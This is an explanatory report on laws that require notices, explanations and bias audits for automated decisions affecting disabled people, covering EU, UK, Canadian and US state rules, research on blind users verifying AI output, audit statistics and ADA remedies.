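The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software and systems that decide who gets public benefits. Under Article 16, vendors must make these systems meet EU accessibility requirements. Article 26 requires organizations that use them to tell people that they are subject to such a system, and employers must tell workers and their representatives before starting to use one. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, so it would fill the gap in the GDPR.

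Most of these duties won't apply for another year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, delayed Articles 16 and 26 for these systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The EU said technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment didn't postpone. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, duties the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates, which would mean that the right to an explanation has existed since August 2, 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is among those the EU postponed. An employer could therefore argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk until December 2027. That reading would leave Article 86 with no effect for 16 months, but it fits the text, so the GDPR is the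 safer basis for anyone who wants an explanation now.

The Act also exempts many older systems. If a vendor puts a high-risk system on the market before December 2027, the Act's rules for such systems will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. The vendor can keep selling copies of the unchanged system. Vendors and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, so a care agency could use an old formula for years.

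Kowalski (2026) reports that the Act's more general transparency duties, in Article 50, took effect on August 2, 2026. Users must generally be told that a chatbot is AI, and deployers must tell people when software analyses their emotions. This information must meet the applicable accessibility requirements. An applicant interviewed by a chatbot would learn that it was software, but not how it scored the answers.

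Since February 2025 the Act has also banned software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants. The ban would stop an employer from scoring how enthusiastic an autistic applicant looks, but probably not from using a test like Emotify, which asks applicants to interpret other people's faces.

Two of the 2026 amendments could help disabled people indirectly. A new Article 4a lets vendors and deployers process health data to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough, under strict conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. The amended Article 77 gives equality bodies access to the documentation that the Act requires, through the authorities that supervise AI products. Equality bodies won't find much documentation yet, because vendors don't have to write most of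 it for high-risk systems until December 2027.

### Accessibility rules in the EU and Canada

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 28, 2025, covers consumer products and services such as video calls, banking, e-books and online shops. Service providers must publish a description of the service, how it works and how it meets the accessibility requirements. The description must be available in written and oral form and be accessible to disabled people. The Act has the clearest rule on formats of the EU laws discussed here.

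But it doesn't require disclosure of data use or known errors. A deaf customer can find out whether a video service supports real-time text, but the service doesn't have to disclose how often its captions omit the word "not". The smallest service providers are exempt. Ruth couldn't use this law because an employer's hiring test generally isn't a consumer service.

In 2025 Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal agency, issued a national standard on accessible and equitable AI, CAN-ASC-6.2, which covers more of what disability groups have asked for. Under the standard, disabled people should take part throughout a system's life. Organisations should tell them in accessible formats about plans to use AI in decisions, offer an equivalent alternative, and provide a way to complain and get a remedy.

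The Canadian standard is voluntary unless the government adopts it in regulations or an organisation commits to it in a contract. For now, its main use is probably in purchasing. A hospital or city could require vendors to meet it, much as many public bodies already ask for accessibility reports.

### Access requests in Britain

Until 2014, British equality law provided a form for questioning an employer about suspected discrimination, and a tribunal could hold an evasive answer against the employer. Data protection law is more useful now that Parliament has abolished the form. Binns and Kirkham argue that combining data protection and equality law gives disabled people's organisations new ways to challenge harmful uses of AI.

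Ruth could use the two laws together. She could send the employer an access request for her pointer record and use the record to show how the test affected her. If 30 applicants with tremors also obtained their records and sent them to a disability organisation, it could look for the shared disadvantage that an indirect discrimination claim requires.

Binns and Kirkham also point out a conflict between data protection law, which restricts the use of disability status in automated decisions, and equality law, which may in practice require an organisation to take it into account. For example, a system can't allow extra time for a person's tremor without data about it.

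Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule. Organisations may now make most significant decisions entirely by software, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use health data. Under the Act, an organisation answering an access request has to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search.

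British courts aren't bound by the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, though they can take it into account. The Equality Act 2010 gives disabled people a clear right to information in accessible formats, as part of the duty to make reasonable adjustments.

Public bodies must also have "due regard" to equality in everything they do. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that a Welsh police force had breached this duty by not checking its face-recognition software for race or sex bias. The vendor had kept the software's details confidential, but this did not excuse the force. The duty also covers disability, so a council that buys a secret formula for making care decisions could face the same criticism.

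### California's two sets of rules

California has separate rules on discrimination and privacy. The state's Civil Rights Council adopted the discrimination rules, which took effect in October 2025 and cover employers with five or more employees. Under these rules, an employer may not use an automated system that discriminates against disabled applicants. Tests of dexterity or reaction time may do so unless the employer offers an accommodation, and games or puzzles that reveal a disability can count as unlawful medical inquiries. Ruth's game closely resembles both examples.

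These rules don't require employers to tell applicants anything about the software. Employers must keep the data from automated decisions for four years, which preserves the pointer record for a later lawsuit but doesn't let Ruth see it.

The privacy rules require businesses to disclose information about the automated systems they use for significant decisions. Businesses that already use such systems have until January 1, 2027 to comply. Before using a system, a business will have to explain the system's purpose, how it works and which categories of personal information affect the result. If a person asks, the business will also have to explain the system's logic and the outcome for them, but it may withhold trade secrets. Notices must be reasonably accessible to disabled people and follow recognised web standards.

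Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that the rules won't cover many automated systems because they apply only to businesses covered by California's privacy law. These are mostly large companies and those that handle a lot of personal data. Government agencies aren't covered, so the rules won't help someone when an agency's automated system cuts their care budget.

The duties also apply only to software that replaces or nearly replaces human decisions. If a trained recruiter reviews the score along with other information and has the authority to change the result, the employer doesn't have to give the notice or the explanation. People can normally opt out of automated decisions, but an employer may refuse if it uses the system solely to assess ability to do the job and the system works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Ruth would be disputing those points,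 but the employer judges them first.

### Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The old law would also have required a deployer to give people the main reasons for an unfavourable decision.

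The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Before using a system that materially influences an important decision, a deployer must give notice, which can be a prominent link on its website. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language within 30 days. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of data it used. All notices must be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities.

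Ruth would learn from the first notice that software would affect the decision, but not that she would need to click within 1.5 seconds. After the rejection, she would learn the product's name and what kinds of data it used. She could correct an error in her work history but not the score, because the right of correction excludes "opinions, predictions, scores". She could also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The review may help her most, because the reviewer must consider primary evidence and not simply default to the software's result.

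The law lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but it probably wouldn't cover many home-care budgets. It largely exempts organisations subject to the federal health-privacy law, including state Medicaid programmes, except when they act as employers. It also exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning, so an agency with a tool like Idaho's might claim that exemption. The law wouldn't cover a captioning service because it doesn't make decisions about people.

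Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general $46,190 to implement the law in its first budget year, enough for two-fifths of a full-time employee. The law will be in force for only half of that year, but the amount is still very little for a duty that covers employers, lenders, landlords and insurers across the state.

The attorney general issued draft rules on October 6, 2026, and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses should get at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general had promised only an initial focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw found too vague to plan around. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

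A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI has caused some confusion about whether Colorado's AI law is on hold. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, describes enforcement as suspended. But the court order that LawFuel describes stayed the 2024 law, which has been replaced. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the suit could still delay the new law.

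Connecticut's notice would help Ruth more. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), an employer must give each applicant a written notice before the decision. The notice must name the tool and state its purpose, the categories of personal data it will process, the sources of the data and "how the personal data will be assessed". If the employer had to write that the game scored the speed of her clicks, Ruth would know to ask for a different test. An employer that withholds a trade secret must say so and explain the basis for withholding it.

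Connecticut's duty applies to an employer that "deploys" a tool on or after October 1, 2027, and the act defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use. An employer that started using a test in September 2027 could argue that it never has to give anyone notice. The employment sections don't require accessible formats or provide a right to an explanation after a rejection. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that they also don't require employers to assess a tool's risks. Under the act, however, using a tool is no defence to a discrimination complaint, and courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. This gives vendors some reason to test their tools and show the results.

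Illinois already has two laws in force. Since 2020, employers that use AI to analyse video interviews must tell applicants in advance, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. These disclosures would have answered D.K.'s question about whether software would analyse her HireVue interview, one of several she had, but she wasn't applying in Illinois. The law doesn't name anyone to enforce it.

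The second Illinois law, in force since January 2026, bans AI that discriminates in employment and makes it a civil rights violation to use AI without giving notice. The ban covers hiring, but the notice clause mentions only "an employee". An applicant would have to persuade the state or a court that this term includes people who were not hired.

### Records about health software

The most detailed American documentation duty is owed to software users rather than the public. From January 2025, a federal rule required companies that sell certified health-record software to make 31 kinds of information available to users about the predictive tools they supply with it. These include the data behind a tool, its intended use, its known limits, and how the developer tested it for accuracy and fairness. For example, staff at a hospital that uses such a tool to predict which patients will miss appointments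 could check whether the developer had tested it on people who depend on paratransit, the door-to-door transport service for disabled passengers.

The information goes to the software's users, mainly clinicians and hospitals, and patients have no right to it under the rule. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. If the department drops it, hospitals will have less information when they choose a tool, but patients won't lose any notice they now receive.

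### The laws side by side

| Law | What the organisation must disclose, to whom and when | Accessible format | Who enforces it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Data uses and recipients, to everyone at collection; logic of fully automated decisions at collection and on request; a copy of the data on request | "Easily accessible", with no specific formats | Data protection authorities and courts | In force |
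| AI Act, Articles 16 and 26 (EU) | Use of a high-risk system, to the people affected and, before workplace use, to workers | Vendors must make the system itself accessible | National authorities | From December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, to the person on request | Not mentioned | National authorities | In force on its wording, but employers can argue otherwise |
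| European Accessibility Act | How a consumer service meets accessibility requirements, to the public | Yes | National authorities and courts | In force |
| UK GDPR | Much the same as in the EU, with information about significant automated decisions | Yes, through the Equality Act | Data protection regulator and courts | In force, as amended in 2025 |
| Canadian AI standard | Planned use of AI and available alternatives, to disabled people | Yes | Nobody, unless a regulation or contract adopts it | Voluntary |
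| California civil rights rules | Nothing to applicants; employers keep records for four years | Not applicable | State civil rights agency and courts | In force |
| California privacy rules | How the system works, to the person before use; its logic and the outcome on request | Yes | State privacy agency and attorney general | From January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado | Notice before use; the decision and the system's role, to the person within 30 days of an unfavourable result | Yes | Attorney general only | From January 1, 2027 |
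| Connecticut | Tool, purpose, data and method, to each applicant or employee in writing before the decision | Not mentioned | Attorney general only | For tools deployed from October 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Use of AI, to employees; how video analysis works, to applicants before an interview | Not mentioned | State human rights agency and courts for the 2026 law; nobody named for video | In force |
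| Federal health software rule | Data, testing and limits of predictive tools, to the software's users | Not mentioned | Federal health department, through certification | Applied from January 2025; removal proposed |

### One rejection in Berlin, Los Angeles and Dallas

Suppose a large insurer uses the same game in three cities and rejects Ruth automatically on December 7, 2026. She writes that day to ask for her data and the reasons for the rejection.

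In Berlin, she can demand a copy of her pointer record, the names of the companies that received it and the source of any data that didn't come from her. Because software rejected her without human involvement, she can also demand an explanation and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The insurer must normally answer by January 7, 2027. If it claims the scoring is a trade secret, the data protection authority can examine the claim.

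If the insurer needs more time because the request is complex, it can take until March 7. That could be too late for her discrimination claim, because Germany's equal-treatment act of 2006 gave rejected applicants two months to claim in writing. Ruth would be wise to send the claim before she has the evidence. Equality law gives her no general right to the employer's reasons. In *Meister v Speech Design* (2012), a German case, the Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant can't demand to know whom the employer hired, but that a court may take a complete refusal of information into account as a sign of discrimination.

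German disability law also requires the insurer to tell Ruth promptly why it rejected her if three conditions are met. She must have official status as severely disabled, the insurer must employ fewer severely disabled people than the law requires, and the workplace representative for severely disabled employees must object to the rejection.

In Los Angeles, Ruth can demand the personal information that the insurer holds about her, including the pointer record, if California's privacy law covers the insurer. The law has protected job applicants since 2023. The insurer has until January 21 to answer, or March 7 if it extends the deadline. It doesn't yet have to explain the game's logic. If it had tested and rejected her in January instead, it would have had to notify her before the game and give her an explanation afterwards if she asked for one.

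In Dallas, the insurer can ignore nearly all of Ruth's letter. CHRO Association's *Connecticut's New AI Law Puts Employers on Notice* lists Texas among the states that have passed laws on AI in employment. But the Texas act, in force since January 2026, mainly bans AI intended to discriminate, and its disclosure duties apply to government agencies and health-care providers. The state's privacy law doesn't cover people when they apply for jobs. Ruth can still ask for an accommodation under the ADA, and federal credit-reporting law may entitle her to a notice if the insurer relied on an outside company's report about her. She'll probably have to sue to get the pointer record.

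Ruth might get some help from California. If the insurer posts its January notice about the game online, she can read it in Dallas and learn that the game scores how fast she clicks. That could be enough for her to ask for a different test next time.

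## Whether notices, explanations and bias figures help disabled people

Few researchers have studied how disabled people use notices and explanations, and most of their studies involved blind users of apps that describe photographs. The best evidence on hiring notices comes from New York City, which has enforced a notice law since July 2023.

### Checking an answer when the input is inaccessible

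A blind person who uses an app to read a letter from the bank can't check the result against the letter, as a sighted person could. Deaf people who rely on captions can't check them against the speech. Findlater, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Issues in AI Systems that Augment Sensory Abilities*, asked how far a deaf person could trust an app that reports important sounds and filters out the rest. If the app filtered out a knock at the door, the user would have no sign of the mistake.

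A user who knows from an app's documentation that it misreads 2% of numbers still can't tell whether it has misread the amount on this month's bill. For that reason, *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* recommends interfaces that let disabled people check whether a result matches its source, even if they can't perceive one or both.

Blind people have developed their own ways to check what visual assistance apps tell them. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 regular users of these apps in autumn 2023. One could often tell canned beans from canned corn by shaking the can. Another rejected an app's report of a shirt's colour after feeling the material. A third checked the extension number an app had read from their office phone by dialling it, and found it was wrong when the call went to the school counsellor.

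These checks work when the person already expects a certain answer or can easily test the result. They help much less with an unfamiliar document. One interviewee's app presented "10/01" on a work form as a deadline of October 1, when the date was January 10, and nothing about the sentence sounded wrong. Using a second app doesn't always resolve the doubt. One interviewee got conflicting answers about the same photo of a room and was left unsure whether an object was a clock or a hat.

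For important documents, some interviewees asked a sighted person for help, which can reduce their privacy. One had their father show them where to point the camera at a utility bill so the photo would include the amount due but not the account number. Researchers have built software that automatically hides private details in photos, but a blind user then has to find out whether it hid the right ones. *Trying to Piece It Together* (Alharbi, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem.

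People can't report errors they didn't notice, so interviews can't show how many they miss. Hong and Kacorri measured this in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024). Twelve blind and low-vision people used an app to identify 15 grocery products at home, then repeated the task. The app was right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of its errors, and they did no better on the second attempt.

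The app ran a much weaker model than current products, so its accuracy is a poor guide to theirs. The finding about how well people catch errors will probably last longer, because some products, such as cans of Diet Coke and Coca-Cola, still feel the same. People may catch fewer than 49% of errors in ordinary life, because the participants in the experiment knew they were looking for mistakes. In nine of the 20 person-app pairings they discussed in interviews, the person never verified the results.

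### Showing people where the software is unsure

Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether they wanted an app to attach a confidence rating to each answer. Some thought a rating would save time because they would know when to fetch a sighted reader. One objected that the software would be "relying on its own measurements", with no correct version of the document to compare against.

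In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tried using disagreement between models as a different signal. They had three models describe each of nine images three times. For each image, 15 blind and low-vision participants received a single description, a list of all nine descriptions, or a version that combined the nine and summarised where the models agreed and disagreed. Participants had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable.

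| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average rating of reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants correctly flagged about five times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description. Mistaken flags also made up a smaller share of the total, so participants weren't simply objecting to everything. This is the most encouraging result in the research on verification, and a company could build the feature without revealing anything about how its models work.

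However, participants relied almost entirely on inconsistency to find errors. If all three models misread a dosage the same way, the summary would list it under "agreements" and the reader would probably trust it more. Chen and colleagues also chose difficult images that were likely to produce disagreement, and used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer errors, but a lower error rate doesn't show a user which answers are wrong. *Beyond Being Accurate* (October 2026), a paper on blind people who design 3D objects, still described users as unable to confirm AI descriptions independently.

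An applicant disputing a video interview is sometimes better off than these users. D.K., the Deaf employee who took the HireVue interview, knew what she had said, so if software did score her answers, she could check a copy of its transcript for errors. An audio recording would be useless to her, even though a company might consider it the more complete record.

### Explanations that assume sight

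Researchers have developed many methods for explaining why a model produced a result. For photographs, a common one is the heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the software. A blind person cannot see the picture or the colours. In *The Perceptual Gap*, Choudhury (2026) searched four leading publication venues for work on this problem. Of 2,936 papers that mentioned accessibility or disability, 147 also used terms for AI and for explanation, and five of those dealt with the problem. Choudhury knew of or found another five elsewhere. A keyword search can miss papers, but not enough to change these results much.

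In *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested AI explanations on users. Only one included people who reported a visual impairment, and none included people with any other disability. Most of the studies used methods that rank the factors behind a result, which software usually displays as a bar chart. A company can easily make this ranking accessible by giving it as a list that a screen reader can read aloud, but a heat map is much harder to put into words.

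Peixoto and colleagues then developed explanations for an imaginary traffic-control system and tried them with people who have sight loss. The researchers' preliminary finding was that simple explanations were easier to follow than detailed ones. Mei and colleagues similarly warn that too much disclosure can overload people and lower their trust.

An explanation can be too simple to help someone contest a decision. "Your score was too low" is easy to follow but gives Ruth nothing to dispute. Her pointer record would be more useful, but might run to thousands of lines. The employer could send her two sentences about the time limit and the cut-off, and offer the full record to anyone who asks.

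For people with intellectual disabilities, such as the Idaho recipients who couldn't read the state's letters, there is hardly any evidence. The preferences of blind people who use technology every day are a poor guide to what those recipients would understand. A notice written for them might read:

> A computer will mark your test. You get a lower mark if you click slowly. You can ask for a different test. Call Ana, or ask someone to call for you.

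The employer could test the notice on five or six people with intellectual disabilities by asking each what they would do next. If they can't answer, the notice has failed, even if it scores well on a readability formula.

People who use speech devices may understand a notice and still have trouble acting on it. Many of them can't answer a voice menu that waits only three seconds for a reply. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees said that app makers who ask for corrections should consider people who use communication aids and don't type. Even users who can reply easily may fail to get an error corrected. When an app called one interviewee's white cane a "hiking pole", the interviewee asked whether it was a white cane, but the app kept calling it a hiking pole.

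### What New York City employers have to disclose

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), at least 10 business days before using such a tool, an employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The notice must include instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation.

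These terms would have helped Ruth more than most of the notices now planned elsewhere, but they have two weaknesses. An employer can put one general notice on the careers section of its website and, after 10 business days, use the tool for any job it advertises later, so an applicant might find the notice on the same day as the test. Applicants can ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as the ADA, requires it.

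The law also requires a yearly audit by an independent auditor, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but doesn't have to compare them by disability. The summary therefore doesn't have to show how disabled applicants fared. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing firm, list the choice of groups among the law's problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

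### How many employers complied

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first large check on the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in the city.

Some of the 95% of employers may have complied with the law. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers email to applicants. Some employers may not use such software. Others may use it and consider themselves exempt, because the law applies only if the software's score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. Two employers could use the same test with the same cut-off, and only the one that gives the score more weight would have to notify applicants.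 Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

The documents that did exist were hard to use. Investigators often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages, and some notices were mixed in with privacy policies and diversity statements. None of the audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and only three notices mentioned the types of data involved. The investigators were trained and were looking for a specific document, so an applicant using a screen reader on an unfamiliar website would probably do worse.

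The published figures also look too good. Of 386 ratios comparing groups, only nine fell below the customary four-fifths threshold. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Vendors argue that publishing results exposes honest companies to lawsuits, and employers seem to have withheld audits for the same reason.

In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that found DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17. It also reports that DCWP had received two complaints in two years, and that only three of the auditors' 12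 test calls to the city's helpline reached the right place.

Complaints are few partly because DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool. Applicants who never received a notice have the clearest grievance, but they usually can't provide those details. In a statement reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller said that DCWP had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI.

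DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve enforcement, and a 2026 local law requires a study of how these tools affect employees. New York's experience so far is good evidence that employers won't disclose much if they decide for themselves whether a law covers them and nobody checks. It can't show whether disclosure reduces discrimination, because employers disclosed so little.

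### Why one ratio says little about disability

Adding disability to the required audit looks like an obvious improvement. It would help less than people might expect. Suppose 2,000 people apply to an employer. Of the 1,920 who disclose no disability, the employer selects 576, or 30%. Of the 80 who disclose one, it selects 18, or 22.5%. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.225}{0.30} = 0.75$$

This is below four-fifths, so the audit would flag the tool. But if the employer had selected two more disabled people, the ratio would have been 0.83 and the tool would have passed. To see whether a gap of this size could easily be luck, a statistician would divide it by the amount of random variation to expect, using the overall selection rate of 29.7%:

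$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.225}{\sqrt{0.297 \times 0.703 \times \left(\frac{1}{1920} + \frac{1}{80}\right)}} \approx 1.4$$

By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if $z$ is at least 1.96. A value of 1.4 means that a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time even if disability made no difference. Neither the employer nor the applicants can use this evidence to show whether the tool is fair.

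Breaking the 80 down by impairment makes the numbers smaller still. Suppose five of them are deaf and the employer rejects all five. If each had the same 30% chance as other applicants, the probability of that result would be

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

or about 17%. It would take nine deaf applicants, all rejected, to bring the figure below 5%. An auditor might not report the group at all, since New York's rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In *Null Compliance*, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason. Applied to disability, the rule would allow them to omit any impairment shared by fewer than 40 of the 2,000 applicants.

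The five deaf applicants may still have a strong case. If the test gave its instructions in an uncaptioned video, each applicant could show how the test excluded them, and the ADA doesn't require a statistical comparison. The figures are weak evidence because they don't record what happened during the test.

Another problem is that the 1,920 may include disabled applicants, because many people don't disclose their disabilities. Suppose 240 of that group have an undisclosed disability and the employer selected 54 of them, also 22.5%. The true comparison is then between 320 disabled applicants and 1,680 others, whose selection rate is 31%. The ratio falls only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72, but $z$ rises to about 3.1, which would be strong evidence of a real difference. The employer made the same decisions in both versions, and only the number of applicants who disclosed a disability differs.

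### Tests that don't depend on who applied

An auditor can avoid these problems by running experiments on the software. In a paired-résumé test, like the one Glazko and colleagues ran on ChatGPT in 2024, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for one sign of disability. The auditor would have to run this test on the product the employer uses now.

Suppose an auditor submits 100 pairs of résumés, with one résumé in each pair mentioning a deaf students' association and the other a chess club. The software gives both résumés the same score in 60 pairs. In the other 40, it scores the chess club résumé higher 30 times and the deaf students' association résumé higher 10 times. If mentioning deafness made no difference, a split at least this unfavorable to the deaf students' association résumés would happen about once in 900 such tests. The auditor would learn more from this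 than from the five real applicants, and nobody would have to reveal a disability. A second set of pairs could test gaps in employment, the proxy at issue in the Workday case.

The method has limits. A chess club isn't neutral, so a careful auditor would vary the comparison. Most disabled applicants don't mention a disability on their résumés, and a tool that ignores such mentions could still mark them down for something else. The method also doesn't work for Ruth's game, because the difficulty is in taking the test.

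For games and video interviews, the auditor needs small groups of testers, each with a different impairment. Such groups are good at revealing serious barriers. If a problem affects half of all people with tremors, the chance that at least one of 10 testers will run into it is

$$1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 99.9\%$$

Small trials are much worse at proving that a test is safe than at finding problems with it. Even if none of 10 testers had difficulty, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. A vendor with this evidence could honestly publish "we tested this with 10 people who have tremors and fixed what they found", but not "accessible to people with tremors".

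Both kinds of test require access to the software, which the vendor controls. If the vendor's lawyers direct the testing, a court may also let the vendor keep the results private, as happened with Workday's bias tests.

### The cost of asking people to reveal a disability

Experiments can't show how an employer's real applicants fared. Measuring that requires knowing which applicants are disabled, and the ADA generally bars employers from asking before a job offer. New York forbids auditors to supply the missing data with software that guesses people's characteristics. This rule is sensible for disability because many guesses would be wrong, and correct ones would expose people who had chosen not to disclose their disability.

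Applicants who volunteer to disclose a disability take a risk that mostly benefits later applicants. *Null Compliance* cites research by Kang and colleagues (2016) showing that diversity statements can backfire by persuading minority applicants to reveal information that then triggers biased decisions. A disabled applicant who has lost jobs after disclosing has good reason not to disclose again, even though the audit is weaker without their data.

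An outside body could reduce the risk by collecting the information separately and never passing names to the employer. It would also need to avoid publishing figures that could identify people. In a small company, reporting that "none of the three deaf applicants was selected" might let a colleague work out who they were.

Pooling data from several employers would help with both problems, and New York already lets an auditor do this when the employers use the same tool. If 30 employers each had five deaf applicants, the auditor would have 150, enough to detect a large difference and to make any one person hard to identify. But the employers may have set different cut-offs for different jobs, so the auditor would need records of those cut-offs before attributing a difference to the tool.

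## Who can go to court, and what a court can order

A judge can make an employer change a hiring game that fails most people with tremors, but only if someone with a right to sue brings the case in time. An auditor who finds the problem can't force the change. The three main parts of the ADA differ on what a person must do before suing and what they can win.

| Law | Before suing | What a private plaintiff can win | What they can't win |
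|---|---|---|---|
| Title I (employers) | File a charge with the EEOC and get a right-to-sue letter | A court order, back pay and lawyers' fees; also damages for intentional discrimination or a refused accommodation | Damages above a cap of $50,000 to $300,000 |
| Title II and section 504 (governments and recipients of federal money) | Nothing | A court order and lawyers' fees; also damages if the discrimination was intentional | Punitive damages and, in most courts, damages for emotional distress |
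| Title III (businesses open to the public) | Nothing | A court order and lawyers' fees | Damages of any kind |

### What a rejected applicant or customer can win

Ruth, the applicant with a hand tremor, would start with the EEOC. Once she received the agency's right-to-sue letter, she would have 90 days to sue. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, received his letter on November 22, 2022, and sued on February 21, 2023, according to Duane Morris' *California Court Dismisses Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* (2024). That was about the last day he could sue. Workday accepted that his EEOC charge covered disparate impact but argued that it didn't cover intentional discrimination. The wording of a charge can therefore narrow a lawsuit before the applicant has seen any evidence. In her charge, Ruth should describe both the rejection and any accommodation she asked for,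 even if she doesn't know how the game scored her.

Under 42 U.S.C. 1981a, an applicant can win damages for intentional discrimination or for a failure to accommodate, but not for disparate impact. The EEOC treats screen-out claims as disparate impact, so the claim that suits Ruth best is probably also the one that pays least. She could still get back pay, which is the difference between what the job would have paid and what she earned elsewhere. Suppose the job paid $900 a week, she earned $600 a week in another one, and the judge ruled after 80 weeks. The insurer hires one in four of the people it interviews, and some courts reduce back pay to reflect such odds. Ruth would receive

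$$(900 - 600) \times 80 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6{,}000$$

dollars. If she had asked for more time and the insurer had refused, she could add damages for distress. Congress capped these, together with any punitive damages, at $50,000 for an employer with 15 to 100 employees, rising to $300,000 for one with more than 500. It set those figures in 1991, and prices have more than doubled since. An employer that made a good-faith effort to find an accommodation with the applicant owes no damages even if the effort failed.

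The judge can order a losing employer to pay the applicant's lawyers and experts. But someone has to pay for the case until then, and few lawyers would pay an expert to analyse pointer logs for a possible award of $6,000. For many applicants the most valuable remedy would be an order to change the test, which would also help people who never sued.

A customer who sues a business under Title III of the ADA can win only an order to fix the problem, not damages. If a bank's telephone assistant can't recognize the speech of a customer with a speech impairment, and the bank fixes it before the judge rules, the case usually ends. Under *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001), the bank then doesn't have to pay the customer's lawyer, even if the lawsuit prompted the fix. Some state laws also allow damages. Under California's Unruh Act, which covers any violation of the ADA, a disabled customer can recover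 at least $4,000 per violation.

### Damages for someone who lost care

A care recipient can sue a state agency under Title II or section 504 without going to another agency first. Damages are harder to get than an injunction. States often have constitutional immunity from damages under Title II, though they generally give it up under section 504 by accepting federal funds.

The Supreme Court narrowed those damages in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022). Jane Cummings, who is deaf and legally blind, asked a physical therapy provider for a sign-language interpreter. The provider refused and suggested other ways to communicate. She went elsewhere and sued for the humiliation. The Court ruled six to three that she couldn't recover damages for emotional distress under section 504 or the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. The majority reasoned that accepting federal money with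 conditions is much like accepting a contract, and that courts don't normally award damages for distress when someone breaks a contract. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that courts do award them for the kinds of contract where a breach is likely to cause serious distress, and that a promise not to discriminate is one of those.

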